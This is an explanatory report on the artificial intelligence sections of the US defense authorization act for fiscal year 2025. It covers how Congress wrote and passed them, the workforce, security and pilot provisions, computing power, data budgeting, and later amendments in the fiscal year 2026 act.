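# The artificial intelligence provisions of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 (Public Law 118-159)

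## How Congress wrote the AI sections, and what it left out

The Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act set US defense policy for fiscal year 2025 (1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025). President Joe Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, and it became Public Law 118-159 ("the Act"). Most of it concerns pay, ships, aircraft and bases, but more than twenty sections deal with artificial intelligence (AI). In those sections, Congress gave new duties to officials at the Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025), ordered trials of AI software, asked for reports on autonomous weapons and stated a policy on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

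The number of AI sections depends on what one counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University went through the final text, roughly 300,000 words, and listed every section that touches on AI. The list has 26 entries if each section of the Act's AI subtitle is counted separately. Some barely qualify. Section 1515, for example, is about protecting DoD's mobile phones and involves AI only because attackers can use it to write fraudulent messages.

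### A law that passes every year

The House and Senate armed services committees write a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row for which Congress passed one, according to *FY2025 NDAA* (2025), a funding overview by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Members call the bill "must-pass", partly because it authorizes military pay and benefits. The 2025 act included a 14.5% raise for certain junior enlisted troops, which few members would want to vote against.

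That reliability attracts other bills. Most bills never reach a final vote, so a member whose proposal is stuck will try to attach it to one that will. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the bill as a "legislative vehicle" for authorizations that are not part of the NDAA proper. The enacted law contains a State Department authorization, an intelligence authorization, a law on support for crime victims and another on which countries may receive certain foreign aid.

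An NDAA authorizes spending, but the money generally comes from a separate appropriations act, and the amounts in the two acts can differ line by line. A statute requires Congress to authorize defense appropriations every year, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has concluded that an appropriation is just as valid without an authorization. The Congressional Research Service therefore treats the authorized amounts as an indicator, not as a floor or ceiling. *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), from the law firm K&L Gates, incorrectly tells clients that the bill "caps defense spending" at $895 billion. The Act set no cap. It authorized $883.7 billion, and the larger figure is a total for national defense that includes programs outside the Act.

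The distinction mattered in practice for the AI sections because Congress never passed a regular defense appropriation for fiscal year 2025. DoD spent the whole year under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that continue funding on roughly the previous year's terms. Congress passed the first on 25 September 2024, and it ran to 20 December (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Fall Human Factors Congressional Outlook of 2024*, 2024). Two days before it expired, a senator urged Congress to pass another stopgap and, in the same floor speech, discussed that morning's vote on the NDAA (Congressional Record, 2024). Continuing resolutions usually bar agencies from starting programs that had no money the year before, which would directly affect the Act's pilots. It is unconfirmed whether the full-year resolution kept that restriction for DoD, so it would be rash to blame the stopgap for a pilot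 that began late.

Since fiscal year 1977, Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 44 days into the fiscal year. This one became law 83 days in, four weeks before a change of president. Many of the AI deadlines run from the date of signature, so the 60-day deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, the 90-day deadlines on 23 March and the 180-day deadlines on 21 June. President Donald Trump's appointees therefore had to carry out the duties Biden had signed into law.

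### The kinds of clause

Many of the AI sections are orders to DoD, but Congress used at least five kinds of clause, which differ widely in what they require. The examples below follow the summaries by ETO and two law firms, Akin Gump (*Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, 2024) and Mintz (*Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*).

| Kind of clause | What it does | Example |
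|---|---|---|
| Dated duty | Obliges an official to do a named thing by a deadline | Section 222: develop distance-learning courses on AI within 180 days |
| Pilot program | Obliges DoD to run a limited trial, to find out whether something is worth doing on a larger scale | Section 237: try AI software in shipyards, depots and contract administration |
| Reporting requirement | Obliges DoD to inform Congress | Section 1066: report every year on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons |
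| Sense of Congress | States an opinion and creates no legal duty | Section 1638: take "particular care" that AI does not expose critical strategic assets |
| Statement of policy | Declares what US policy is, usually with no deadline, penalty or responsible official | Section 1638: keep human decision-making over the use of nuclear weapons |

Section 1638 appears twice because it contains both a sense of Congress and a statement of policy, though its heading mentions only the first. The wording of a duty affects how easily anyone can check compliance. In Section 1007, Congress told the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the military departments to "encourage" the use of AI in auditing DoD's accounts. That is a duty, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that they had failed to carry it out. The same section also requires a briefing to Congress within 180 days, which is easy to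 check.

The act assigns several of the duties to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), DoD's senior official for data and AI. CDAO also stands for the office that official leads.

### From two bills to one law

The House and the Senate each began with their own bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8070 on 22 May 2024 by 57 votes to 1. Members then proposed more than 1,300 floor amendments, which the House Rules Committee cut to 350, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The House passed the bill on 14 June by 217 votes to 199. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill, S. 4638, on 13 June by 22 votes to 3.

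S. 4638 never got a floor vote of its own. On 19 September the committee's chairman, Jack Reed, filed a "managers' package" for himself and the senior Republican, Roger Wicker, which included 93 amendments by other senators. The committee's leaders said the Senate would use the package and the committee's bill together as its starting point for negotiations with the House. The votes and dates come from a second Congressional Research Service paper, a status note on the bill also titled *FY2025 NDAA* (2025).

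The chairmen and senior minority members of the armed services committees led the negotiations to reconcile the two bills, without a formal conference committee, and released a single text on 7 December. Negotiators considered proposals that members of both parties had filed in either chamber, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC and HASC Release Text of FY25 NDAA Agreement*.

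The leaders put the defense text into H.R. 5009, a bill to renew wildlife conservation programs. They chose this bill because the House had passed it in February and the Senate had passed an amended version in September, so they could substitute the defense text as another amendment and needed only one more vote in each chamber. As a result, the Act's official legislative history cites reports by the House Natural Resources Committee and the Senate's environment committee that don't deal with AI or defense. The reports that do are House Report 118-529 and Senate Report 118-188.

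The final steps took less than two weeks. On 10 December, the House voted 211 to 207 to adopt the rule for the debate, which also covered a bill on efficiency standards for clothes washers (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2024). The House passed the defense text on 11 December, 281 to 140. The Senate agreed to it without changes on 18 December, 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December.

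### Where the AI sections came from

Akin Gump traced fourteen sections on AI and related computing to either the House or the Senate bill, and ten came from the Senate. These include the sections on DoD's AI workforce, the security of AI models, the two pilots, and advanced computing. The four from the House cover AI courses, the use of AI in audits, an inventory of DoD's cloud computing, and nuclear weapons. The count makes the split look cleaner than it was, because the House bill also had its own provisions on the AI workforce and on AI in biotechnology.

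Some of the ideas began outside the armed services committees. Section 1087, which sets up a working group on AI with US allies, is a revised version of a separate bill, the Five AIs Act, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions*. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024), which Congress created to advise it, traced the defense act's biotechnology provisions to proposals it had made in May 2024. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans use machines, had lobbied for provisions on human factors at DoD. Section 1531 orders a human factors initiative for AI systems, but this does not prove that the society's lobbying led to the section.

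The intelligence committees negotiated the Intelligence Authorization Act separately and attached it to the defense act as Division F, with its own *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*. Section 6504 of that division establishes an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency.

The negotiators issued a joint explanatory statement on the defense text. It appears in the House pages of the Congressional Record for 10 December and has the same standing as a conference committee's statement. At least one Senate proposal was narrowed before enactment. The managers' package that the Senate Armed Services Committee leaders filed in September provided for a center for AI-enabled weapons and gave DoD 180 days to send Congress a plan for establishing it. Section 1534 of the Act, according to its title and ETO's summary, calls only for an evaluation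 of such a center. Akin Gump's December summary, however, still describes the section as a requirement to establish one.

For biotechnology, the House wanted a plan for a secure computing environment for testing AI models trained on biological data. The Senate wanted a pilot program to develop and demonstrate near-term uses, and section 236 of the final act is a pilot program.

### What stayed out

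Many people in Washington expected the NDAA to include much more AI law than it did. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had been working on a package of AI bills to add to must-pass legislation in the last weeks of that Congress. The day after the compromise text came out, Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the deal "didn't materialize". No source on record gives a clearer reason for the package's absence.

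The best-known proposal left out was the CREATE AI Act, which would have given the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers, a permanent basis in law. Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Anna Eshoo, who led the bill in their chambers, argued that universities and students could not pay for the computing power that large companies have, and that a handful of firms would otherwise decide the direction of AI research. The House Science Committee approved the House version in September 2024 (*Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*).

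Through the PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495), Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis wanted agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying or using it, and to write safeguards into their contracts. They argued that the government was already buying these systems without consistent rules. The bill's official purpose in the Congressional Record was the safe, responsible and agile procurement, development and use of AI by the federal government.

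Representative Ted Lieu sought an amendment on AI standards for federal agencies. Earlier in 2024 he had introduced a bill to make agencies follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, on the view that the government should meet the standards it recommends to others. ETO's list of the Act's AI sections contains no such government-wide requirement. No public record was found of why the amendment failed, or at what stage.

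Several explanations are possible, but none is quite sufficient. Timing may have mattered, since Senate committees formally reported the PREPARED for AI Act on 16 December and the CREATE AI Act on 17 December, more than a week after the defense text was final. But a committee can vote on a bill months before it files the paperwork, so these dates are weak evidence of how ready the bills were. Subject matter may also have mattered, since the Five AIs Act, which was included, concerned DoD, while the three proposals above concerned civilian science or the government as a whole. Yet the negotiators accepted plenty of civilian material, including up to $500 million for regional technology hubs and over $3 billion to replace Chinese telecommunications equipment. Mintz points to partisan disagreement over how urgently to regulate AI, but that fits the failure of comprehensive legislation better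 than the failure of these particular bills, since Heinrich's and Peters's proposals both had Republican co-sponsors. The remaining explanation is the collapse of the Schumer–Johnson deal, but neither man's office put the details of the deal on the record.

The bills then lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. A year later, Congress also left that year's most contested AI proposal, a measure to override state AI laws, out of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. MeriTalk reported that the measure had President Trump's support but met strong opposition from both parties.

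### Whether the Act regulates AI

Mintz concludes that the AI provisions that passed "do not substantially regulate the use of AI" and instead direct defense agencies to support its adoption. This is true of most of the text. The pilots, the computing program, the training courses and the audit clause all push DoD to use more AI. Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House committee, promoted the bill in similar terms. GovCIO Media's *Congress Prioritizes AI, Modernization in Defense Funding Bill* quotes him as saying that it "speeds" AI that would give the United States an advantage in a conflict with China. Nothing on ETO's list sets general rules for companies that develop or sell AI.

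But Mintz based its verdict on a selection of sections that leaves out most of the evidence against it. Its summary doesn't mention the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons under Section 1066. It quotes the opinion in Section 1638 about protecting strategic assets but not the statement of policy on human control of nuclear weapons. It also omits Section 1078, which orders a study of unmanned ground vehicles made by certain foreign entities and bars DoD from procuring them if the study finds a threat to national security. That prohibition is real but conditional, and it targets the manufacturer's nationality more than the software.

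The verdict therefore holds if amended to say that the Act places some checks on DoD's own use of AI, mainly by making officials report to Congress, but almost no outright limits. Mintz has less support for calling these the first AI provisions that the 118th Congress passed, because the same Congress had enacted the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 (Public Law 118-31) a year earlier, and that law also had AI sections.

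## The AI workforce, the chief AI officer and the security of AI models

Congress based Section 221 on a GAO audit, in places copying it almost word for word. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. DoD had made that workforce a strategic priority in 2018 but five years later still had not officially defined it, so it could not assess its current workforce or forecast its future needs.

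In 2021 the Joint AI Center, then DoD's central AI office, interviewed people from 16 DoD organizations, 11 of which gave the missing definition as a reason for not having started on an AI workforce strategy. Job titles are a poor substitute for a definition. When the center surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, about a quarter of the 93 who replied were operations researchers, a tenth at most were computer scientists, and some were meteorologists. GAO warns that the results don't generalize.

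DoD responded by defining five AI "work roles", each with its own tasks, required skills and three-digit code. An AI and machine learning specialist, for instance, designs, develops and modifies AI applications. By late 2023 DoD had approved the roles, but it had not loaded the codes into its personnel systems or decided what training each role requires. The CDAO had warned other offices that they might have to do some of this work, but it had not assigned the work to any.

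Each of GAO's three recommendations has a counterpart in the full text of Section 221, published in ETO's archive of AI laws (ETO AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221*).

| GAO's recommendation | What Congress required in Section 221 | DoD's own target date | Status at GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for the remaining steps | A Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer, appointed by 30 April 2025 | March 2027 | Open |
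| Set a timeline for those steps | AI roles coded in personnel data, and a qualification program | September 2026, for the coding | Open |
| Bring DoD's Human Capital Operating Plan (its staffing plan) into line with its other plans, and use consistent AI terms | The same, as a duty of the new officer | None given | Open, partially addressed |

Congress required a single civilian official to be responsible for the work, whereas GAO would have let the CDAO assign the tasks. GAO had also asked for a timeline, but Congress set no date for the coding or the qualification program. The only time limit is 30 September 2030, when the official's appointment expires. Congress also did not specify where in DoD the official sits or how the post relates to the CDAO.

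Congress first offered the post to DoD in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, which said the Secretary "may" appoint such an officer. In *Appointing a Department of Defense Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the Secretary to fill the post at once. The board wanted to shorten the title to "Digital People Officer". It also wanted the officer to have a direct line to the Secretary, because the military services control most personnel decisions and a weak official could not influence them. The authority for the post lapsed on 30 September 2024. Less than three months later, Congress revived it and changed "may" to "shall", which made the appointment mandatory.

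We found no public record of anyone holding the post under either law. DoD could have appointed someone without announcing it, so it didn't necessarily miss the April 2025 deadline.

The record on coding is also limited. DoD's target dates come from a plan it gave GAO in August 2024, four months before the Act, so they are not a response to Section 221. DoD also said in the plan that it would need more money to finish the work. As of September 2025, GAO had received nothing further on any of the three recommendations. On its *DoW Digital Workforce* page, the CDAO gives a more ambitious goal of coding half of the "Total Force" during 2025, but no result. It is unconfirmed whether DoD met that goal or the September 2026 date.

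Congress also required DoD to send it a report on the 2020 law's implementation plan by 23 March 2025 and to brief it by 20 August 2025. In the briefing, DoD had to identify which positions belonged to the AI workforce, which others should belong, and which required AI skills. GAO had said that DoD could not answer largely these same questions. It is unconfirmed whether DoD gave the briefing.

According to MeriTalk's account of a later GAO report, DoD cut more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10% of the total, without consistently analyzing the effects. Without complete coding, DoD would have struggled to work out how many AI specialists it had lost.

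Two smaller sections deal with training. Section 222 requires distance-learning courses on AI, which were due by 21 June 2025. Section 232, according to ETO, directs the Secretary to expand and promote Digital On-Demand, an existing program that teaches the basics of data and AI across DoD. Both sections are for general education, so neither depends on a definition of the AI workforce. The effect of either section on enrollment is unconfirmed.

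### The Governing Council and other people's models

Section 225 concerns the models themselves. In it, Congress gave new duties to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council, a committee of senior DoD officials. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*, the Council must:

- work out which AI models and other advanced AI technologies could endanger national security in an adversary's hands, and assess them;
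- develop strategies to stop adversary countries from gaining unauthorized access to "potent" AI models, or using them;
- recommend laws or administrative action on AI to Congress and the relevant federal agencies.

Congress did not define "potent" or set a deadline. The last duty is the broadest because it covers the whole "field of artificial intelligence," not just defense.

The Council dates from the previous year's act. ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521* lists its members, who include four under secretaries, the Chief Information Officer and the heads of procurement for the military departments. The CDAO chairs it, and it must meet at least twice each fiscal year. Its original job was to oversee DoD's own use of data and AI through guidance, for example on ethics and on who may access models and data.

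Private companies own most of the models that an adversary would want to steal. Neither section gives the Council any power to inspect such a model, demand information about it or order its owner to protect it. Individual members have some leverage, since procurement officials can put security terms into DoD's contracts and the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security can arrange for a company to be warned about a threat. But the contracts don't bind a company that sells nothing to DoD, and a company can ignore a warning. For anything more, the Council has to persuade Congress or another department, so its recommendations are probably its strongest tool.

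ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) describes a June 2024 proposal that would have made the first duty easier. The President would have set up procedures for notifying the government of AI-related security risks, and the government would have briefed AI vendors on threats. ETO's list of enacted sections has no equivalent. The Council therefore has to assess the most advanced models using what their owners choose to share and what the government can learn by other means.

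The Council must report on its activities to the Secretary and Congress every 18 months. The first report was due in June 2024, so the first one after Section 225 was enacted was due by about December 2025. Congress did not require DoD to publish these reports, and it is unconfirmed whether the Council has produced a list of dangerous models, a strategy or a recommendation.

### The CDAO moves down a level

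The Council's chair has less standing in the Pentagon than when Congress passed the Act. DoD created the Joint AI Center in 2018 and placed it under the Chief Information Officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered DoD to create the CDAO as the center's successor, reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary. The office also absorbed the roles of DoD's Chief Data Officer, its analytics office and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

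The office's role remained unclear despite its access to the Deputy Secretary. Its charter was due in June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, and officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role, according to the DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of how the office governs AI. They attributed the delay to the amount of coordination the charter needed and to a staff shortage in the office that publishes DoD policy.

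On 14 August 2025, six days before the workforce briefing was due, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He wrote in a memo that the move would put one official in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation, have researchers work more closely with the people who put AI into operation, and make it clearer who should maintain and pay for DoD's main AI platforms. According to MeriTalk, a defense official said the move would not add layers of review.

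Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the Joint AI Center's first director, disagreed. He said that taking an office away from the Deputy Secretary, whatever the intent, signals to the force that "this isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion" and cites the precedent of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. That unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement had "impeded its influence". Congress responded in the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 by making the unit's director report directly to the Secretary. One precedent is limited evidence, and the CDAO's overdue charter suggests that reporting directly to top leadership does not guarantee results. Still, Shanahan's argument has some merit where the CDAO must get other offices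 to act, as with workforce coding.

The move also left the CDAO in the awkward position of reporting to a member of the Governing Council, which the CDAO still chairs because Feinberg's memo preserved the role's statutory responsibilities.

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in the same direction. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a single group, led by Under Secretary Emil Michael, that includes the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and the research agency DARPA. Shanahan, milder this time, told Breaking Defense that he liked the rationale but saw the lines between the organizations blurring and predicted "friction ahead".

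DoD announced on 13 November 2026 that it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The order does not amend existing law, so the office keeps the CDAO's duties under the Act, which include planning for the cost of data and running trials of target recognition software.

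It has become harder to see who carries them out. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, while earlier versions listed other officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were vacant, and DoD spokespeople did not provide an updated organizational chart. MeriTalk reported that the office had already lost many senior leaders and technical staff by the time of the 2025 move.

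### The AI Security Center

Section 6504 deals with attacks on AI systems. It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), DoD's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to establish the AI Security Center within the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center by 23 March 2025.

The center focuses mainly on "counter-artificial intelligence", which ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* defines as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, an attacker might query a model repeatedly to find inputs that make it fail. The center must develop guidance against such techniques and promote the secure adoption of AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security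 systems.

The NSA already had a center with this name. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reports that General Paul Nakasone announced it while he was the agency's director. He left that job before Congress wrote the Act. In practice, the Act therefore mostly gave the center legal protection. The director may not close it until 23 December 2027, three years after enactment, and must explain the reasons to the intelligence committees at least six months before closing it.

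An earlier draft, ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would also have had the center run a subsidized test bed where academic and private researchers could study AI security, including on companies' proprietary models with the companies' consent. The center would also have coordinated with the AI Safety Institute, a civilian government body that tested AI models. Congress dropped these provisions. The test bed would have given the government a regular way to learn about the weaknesses of private models, something the Governing Council also lacks.

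### What Congress added a year later

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, returned to most of these subjects. The closest link is Section 6601, which amends Section 6504. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA's center must also write guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by hostile states. To do so, the agency must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the points in its supply chain that would help an adversary most. It may work with companies that volunteer and may supply computing resources for this work.

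The NSA's advice on AI security overlaps with the Governing Council's duty to plan how to keep powerful models from adversaries. The NSA is better placed to do this work because it is a cybersecurity agency with a dedicated center and an explicit duty to publish. But Congress set no deadline, let the agency choose between classified and unclassified versions, and did not require any company to follow the advice.

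Section 1512 of the FY2026 act requires a security policy for all the AI that DoD uses. The policy must cover risks such as data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train a model) and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and a report on threats and protective measures was due by 31 August, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether DoD delivered either document.

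The neighboring Section 1513 requires DoD to draw up AI security standards and apply them, through contracts, to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI, after weighing the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that DoD will give security much weight. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

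Section 1533 covers the quality of the AI models that DoD itself uses, which Section 225 did not address. A team led by the CDAO must write a standard framework for assessing these models by 1 June 2027, and DoD must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in DoD use it each year, and systems used purely for research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. They also note that companies release new frontier models several times a year, so the first assessments could cover models that DoD no longer relies on.

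Section 1535 provides for an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare DoD for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at practically any intellectual task. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the committee must also study adversaries' progress and how commanders could override such systems. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and the CDAO, who had stopped reporting to the Deputy Secretary four months earlier, is an ordinary member.

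DoD had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. As of 30 June, there was no public information on whether it had done so, according to Basumallik and colleagues, though Congress had not required an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth to have staff briefed on the plans within 60 days. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may have met only three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

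## Pilot programs, computing power and the cost of data

Another group of sections deals with getting AI into everyday use at DoD. Congress ordered software trials, more computing capacity and better budgeting for data. In section 237, it asked for hard evidence of results but also gave DoD an option that makes such evidence difficult to produce.

According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 237*, the Secretary of Defense had until 21 February 2025 to begin a pilot program on whether AI software can improve "workflow and operations" at the depots, shipyards and other factories that DoD runs itself, and in contract administration. The latter includes some of the work of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors' performance. Congress told DoD to use "best in breed" software, a phrase it did not define, and to show that the software connects to DoD's official record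 systems.

Within a year of the pilot's start, the Secretary must send the armed services committees a report that evaluates each software platform, explains how the work changed and quantifies the effect at each site. With only an average, Congress could miss a shipyard where the software failed. Congress did not ask for results this specific in any of the other sections below.

### The option to designate an existing project

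Congress let the Secretary either start a new pilot or designate an existing DoD initiative as one. Designation requires no new contract and perhaps no new money, which was an advantage in a year of stopgap funding. It can also be sensible because an existing project already has users and data connections, and a second one might only duplicate it.

The report is the difficult part, because DoD can't measure what software does for a depot without knowing how the depot performed before it. Suppose a depot installed scheduling software in 2023 and DoD designated that project in February 2025. Unless someone recorded repair times before 2023, DoD has nothing to compare the new ones with. DoD could also pick a project that it already knew had gone well, which would tell Congress little about how the software would perform elsewhere.

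The report's due date is unclear because it falls one year after the "commencement of the pilot program", and a designated project may have begun long before the Act. The sensible reading is that the year starts at designation, but Congress did not say so or require DoD to announce a designation. If DoD started on the last permitted day, the report was due by 21 February 2026.

Section 237 names one project that was already running, DCMA's Modernization and Analytics Initiative. In its fiscal year 2025 budget documents, the Department of Defense (DoD) describes the initiative as the core of a modernization strategy that DCMA established in fiscal year 2020. The initiative is meant to modernize and integrate the agency's aging contract administration software. That makes it an obvious candidate for the contract half of the pilot but a poor test of AI, because faster contract reviews could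 result from either the AI or the replacement of old software. DoD would also need something else for the depots and shipyards, because Congress required the pilot to cover both areas.

A separate bill by Senator Mike Rounds, *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to carry out a pilot program*, has nearly the same wording but lacks the designation option. AGORA's copy of the bill would also have required DoD to spend or commit at least $35 million. Congress left this minimum out of Section 237, so a very small trial could satisfy the law. A spending minimum encourages buying software whether or not anyone needs it, but it would have made a purely nominal pilot much harder.

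No public record has been found showing whether DoD designated an initiative, which one it chose, or any results. Congress did not require DoD to publish the report, so DoD may have delivered it without public notice.

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires two pilots of commercial AI in logistics, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* The Army, Navy and Air Force also had 90 days to launch pilots that use commercial AI to improve ground vehicle maintenance, which is close to the work that depots do. Unless DoD reported early, Congress ordered the new pilots before receiving the written evaluation of the earlier pilots that it had requested a year before.

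### More computing power, with a limit on its use

In Section 1532, Congress turned from software to the machines that run it. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024) contains the text, which gives the Secretary five connected tasks:

1. Set up a program, or designate an existing one, to meet the testing and processing needs of advanced AI.
2. Expand DoD's high-performance computing, either on its own bases or through commercial cloud services.
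3. Dedicate part of the new capacity to AI accelerators, the specialized chips on which developers train and run large models.
4. Write a roadmap of the computing DoD will need over the period of its multiyear spending plan, with estimates of demand, security standards, milestones and resources.
5. Use the new capacity to develop AI systems with "general-purpose military applications" that can handle text, audio and graphics.

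The Secretary must also consult the Department of Energy, which has its own national laboratories and advanced computing programs, so that the two departments do not duplicate each other's work.

None of the five tasks has a deadline. Congress did not say how large the accelerators' share should be or require DoD to send it the roadmap or any other report. Section 1532 calls for far more ambitious work than Section 237 but, unlike that section, gives Congress no routine way to find out whether DoD has done it. It is unconfirmed whether DoD has designated a program, finished the roadmap or developed a model under Section 1532.

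The limit bars DoD, "to the extent practical", from using the accelerators to develop new AI systems that duplicate readily available commercial or open-source products, if those products meet DoD's security standards or could reasonably do so. This seems to conflict with the fifth task, since companies already sell general-purpose models that handle text, audio and images.

The two can be reconciled because Congress expressly allowed DoD to start from a commercial or open model and fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of data). A general chatbot trained from scratch would probably duplicate something on the market, but a model tuned on DoD's own maintenance records or intelligence reports would not. On this reading, Congress wanted DoD to adapt existing models where it could and build new ones only where the market had nothing suitable.

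Vendors have since come to offer DoD much more. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the military access to generative AI from companies such as Google and xAI. Hegseth later said that DoD would "very soon" have the world's leading models on all its unclassified and classified networks. Basumallik and colleagues report that a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

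Each of these steps tightens the limit in Section 1532. Security was the strongest reason for DoD to build its own model, and that reason weakens every time a commercial model is cleared for another classified network. Kraus does not connect GenAI.mil with Section 1532, and the platform alone would not fulfill the order to develop military systems, because it gives DoD access to models that other organizations developed. DoD would also have to do some adapting of its own.

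There is still an argument for DoD to build its own models. In February 2026, DoD and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over contract terms. Section 1532 requires DoD to consider whether a commercial product is readily available and secure enough, but it does not mention the supplier's conditions of use. If a company forbids a use DoD wants, DoD could argue that the product is not "readily available" for that purpose and that it may build a substitute. Buying from several vendors is a cheaper protection against such disputes, though it fails if they all impose the same condition. In practice, the order to develop general-purpose systems has probably become an order to customize other developers' models, with building from scratch as a fallback.

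Congress amended Section 1532 through Section 1531 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which is unrelated to Section 1531 of the 2025 act, on human factors. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Secretary must now ensure that plans for data centers on military bases account for energy and usage requirements. The original list of things to assess in the roadmap did not mention electricity. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the change applies to data centers on bases, not to the commercial cloud services that DoD may use instead.

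The 2026 act also provides for a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which staff can test AI tools without affecting the systems DoD relies on. The CDAO had to set up the task force by 1 April 2026 and brief Congress by 1 August. Basumallik and colleagues praise Congress for including staff with little technical skill, but they point out that the text gives less detail on how successful experiments move from the sandbox into real use. Section 237 has a similar weakness, because Congress asked for a report on the pilot but did not specify what should happen if the software works.

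### Budgeting for data

An AI system continues to cost money after it is delivered. A model that recognizes vehicles in drone footage, for example, will need new labeled images when an adversary fields a new vehicle. If the program's budget covers only the software, someone has to find the money for those images later, or the model becomes less accurate.

In Section 1533, Congress told the CDAO to write a plan that would make such costs part of the normal budget. Any program with an AI component would have to estimate what types of data it needs to train, maintain and improve that component, and what it will cost to acquire the data and keep it up to date. The text, also in AGORA, specifies what the plan must contain:

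- an assessment of DoD's current AI programs, with the sources and costs of their training data;
- an estimate of data costs that current and proposed programs have not yet included in their budgets;
- an estimate of the cost of preparing data, for instance by labeling it, and of protecting government data from unauthorized use during training;
- a schedule that matches budget milestones to the main design and purchasing decisions;
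- a method for including data in the lifetime cost estimates of future programs.

The second item could be the most revealing, since DoD would have to estimate costs that it already expects, or should expect, but has not planned to pay. The first would be slow work, because DoD would have to know which of its programs contain AI, including those where AI is only a small component.

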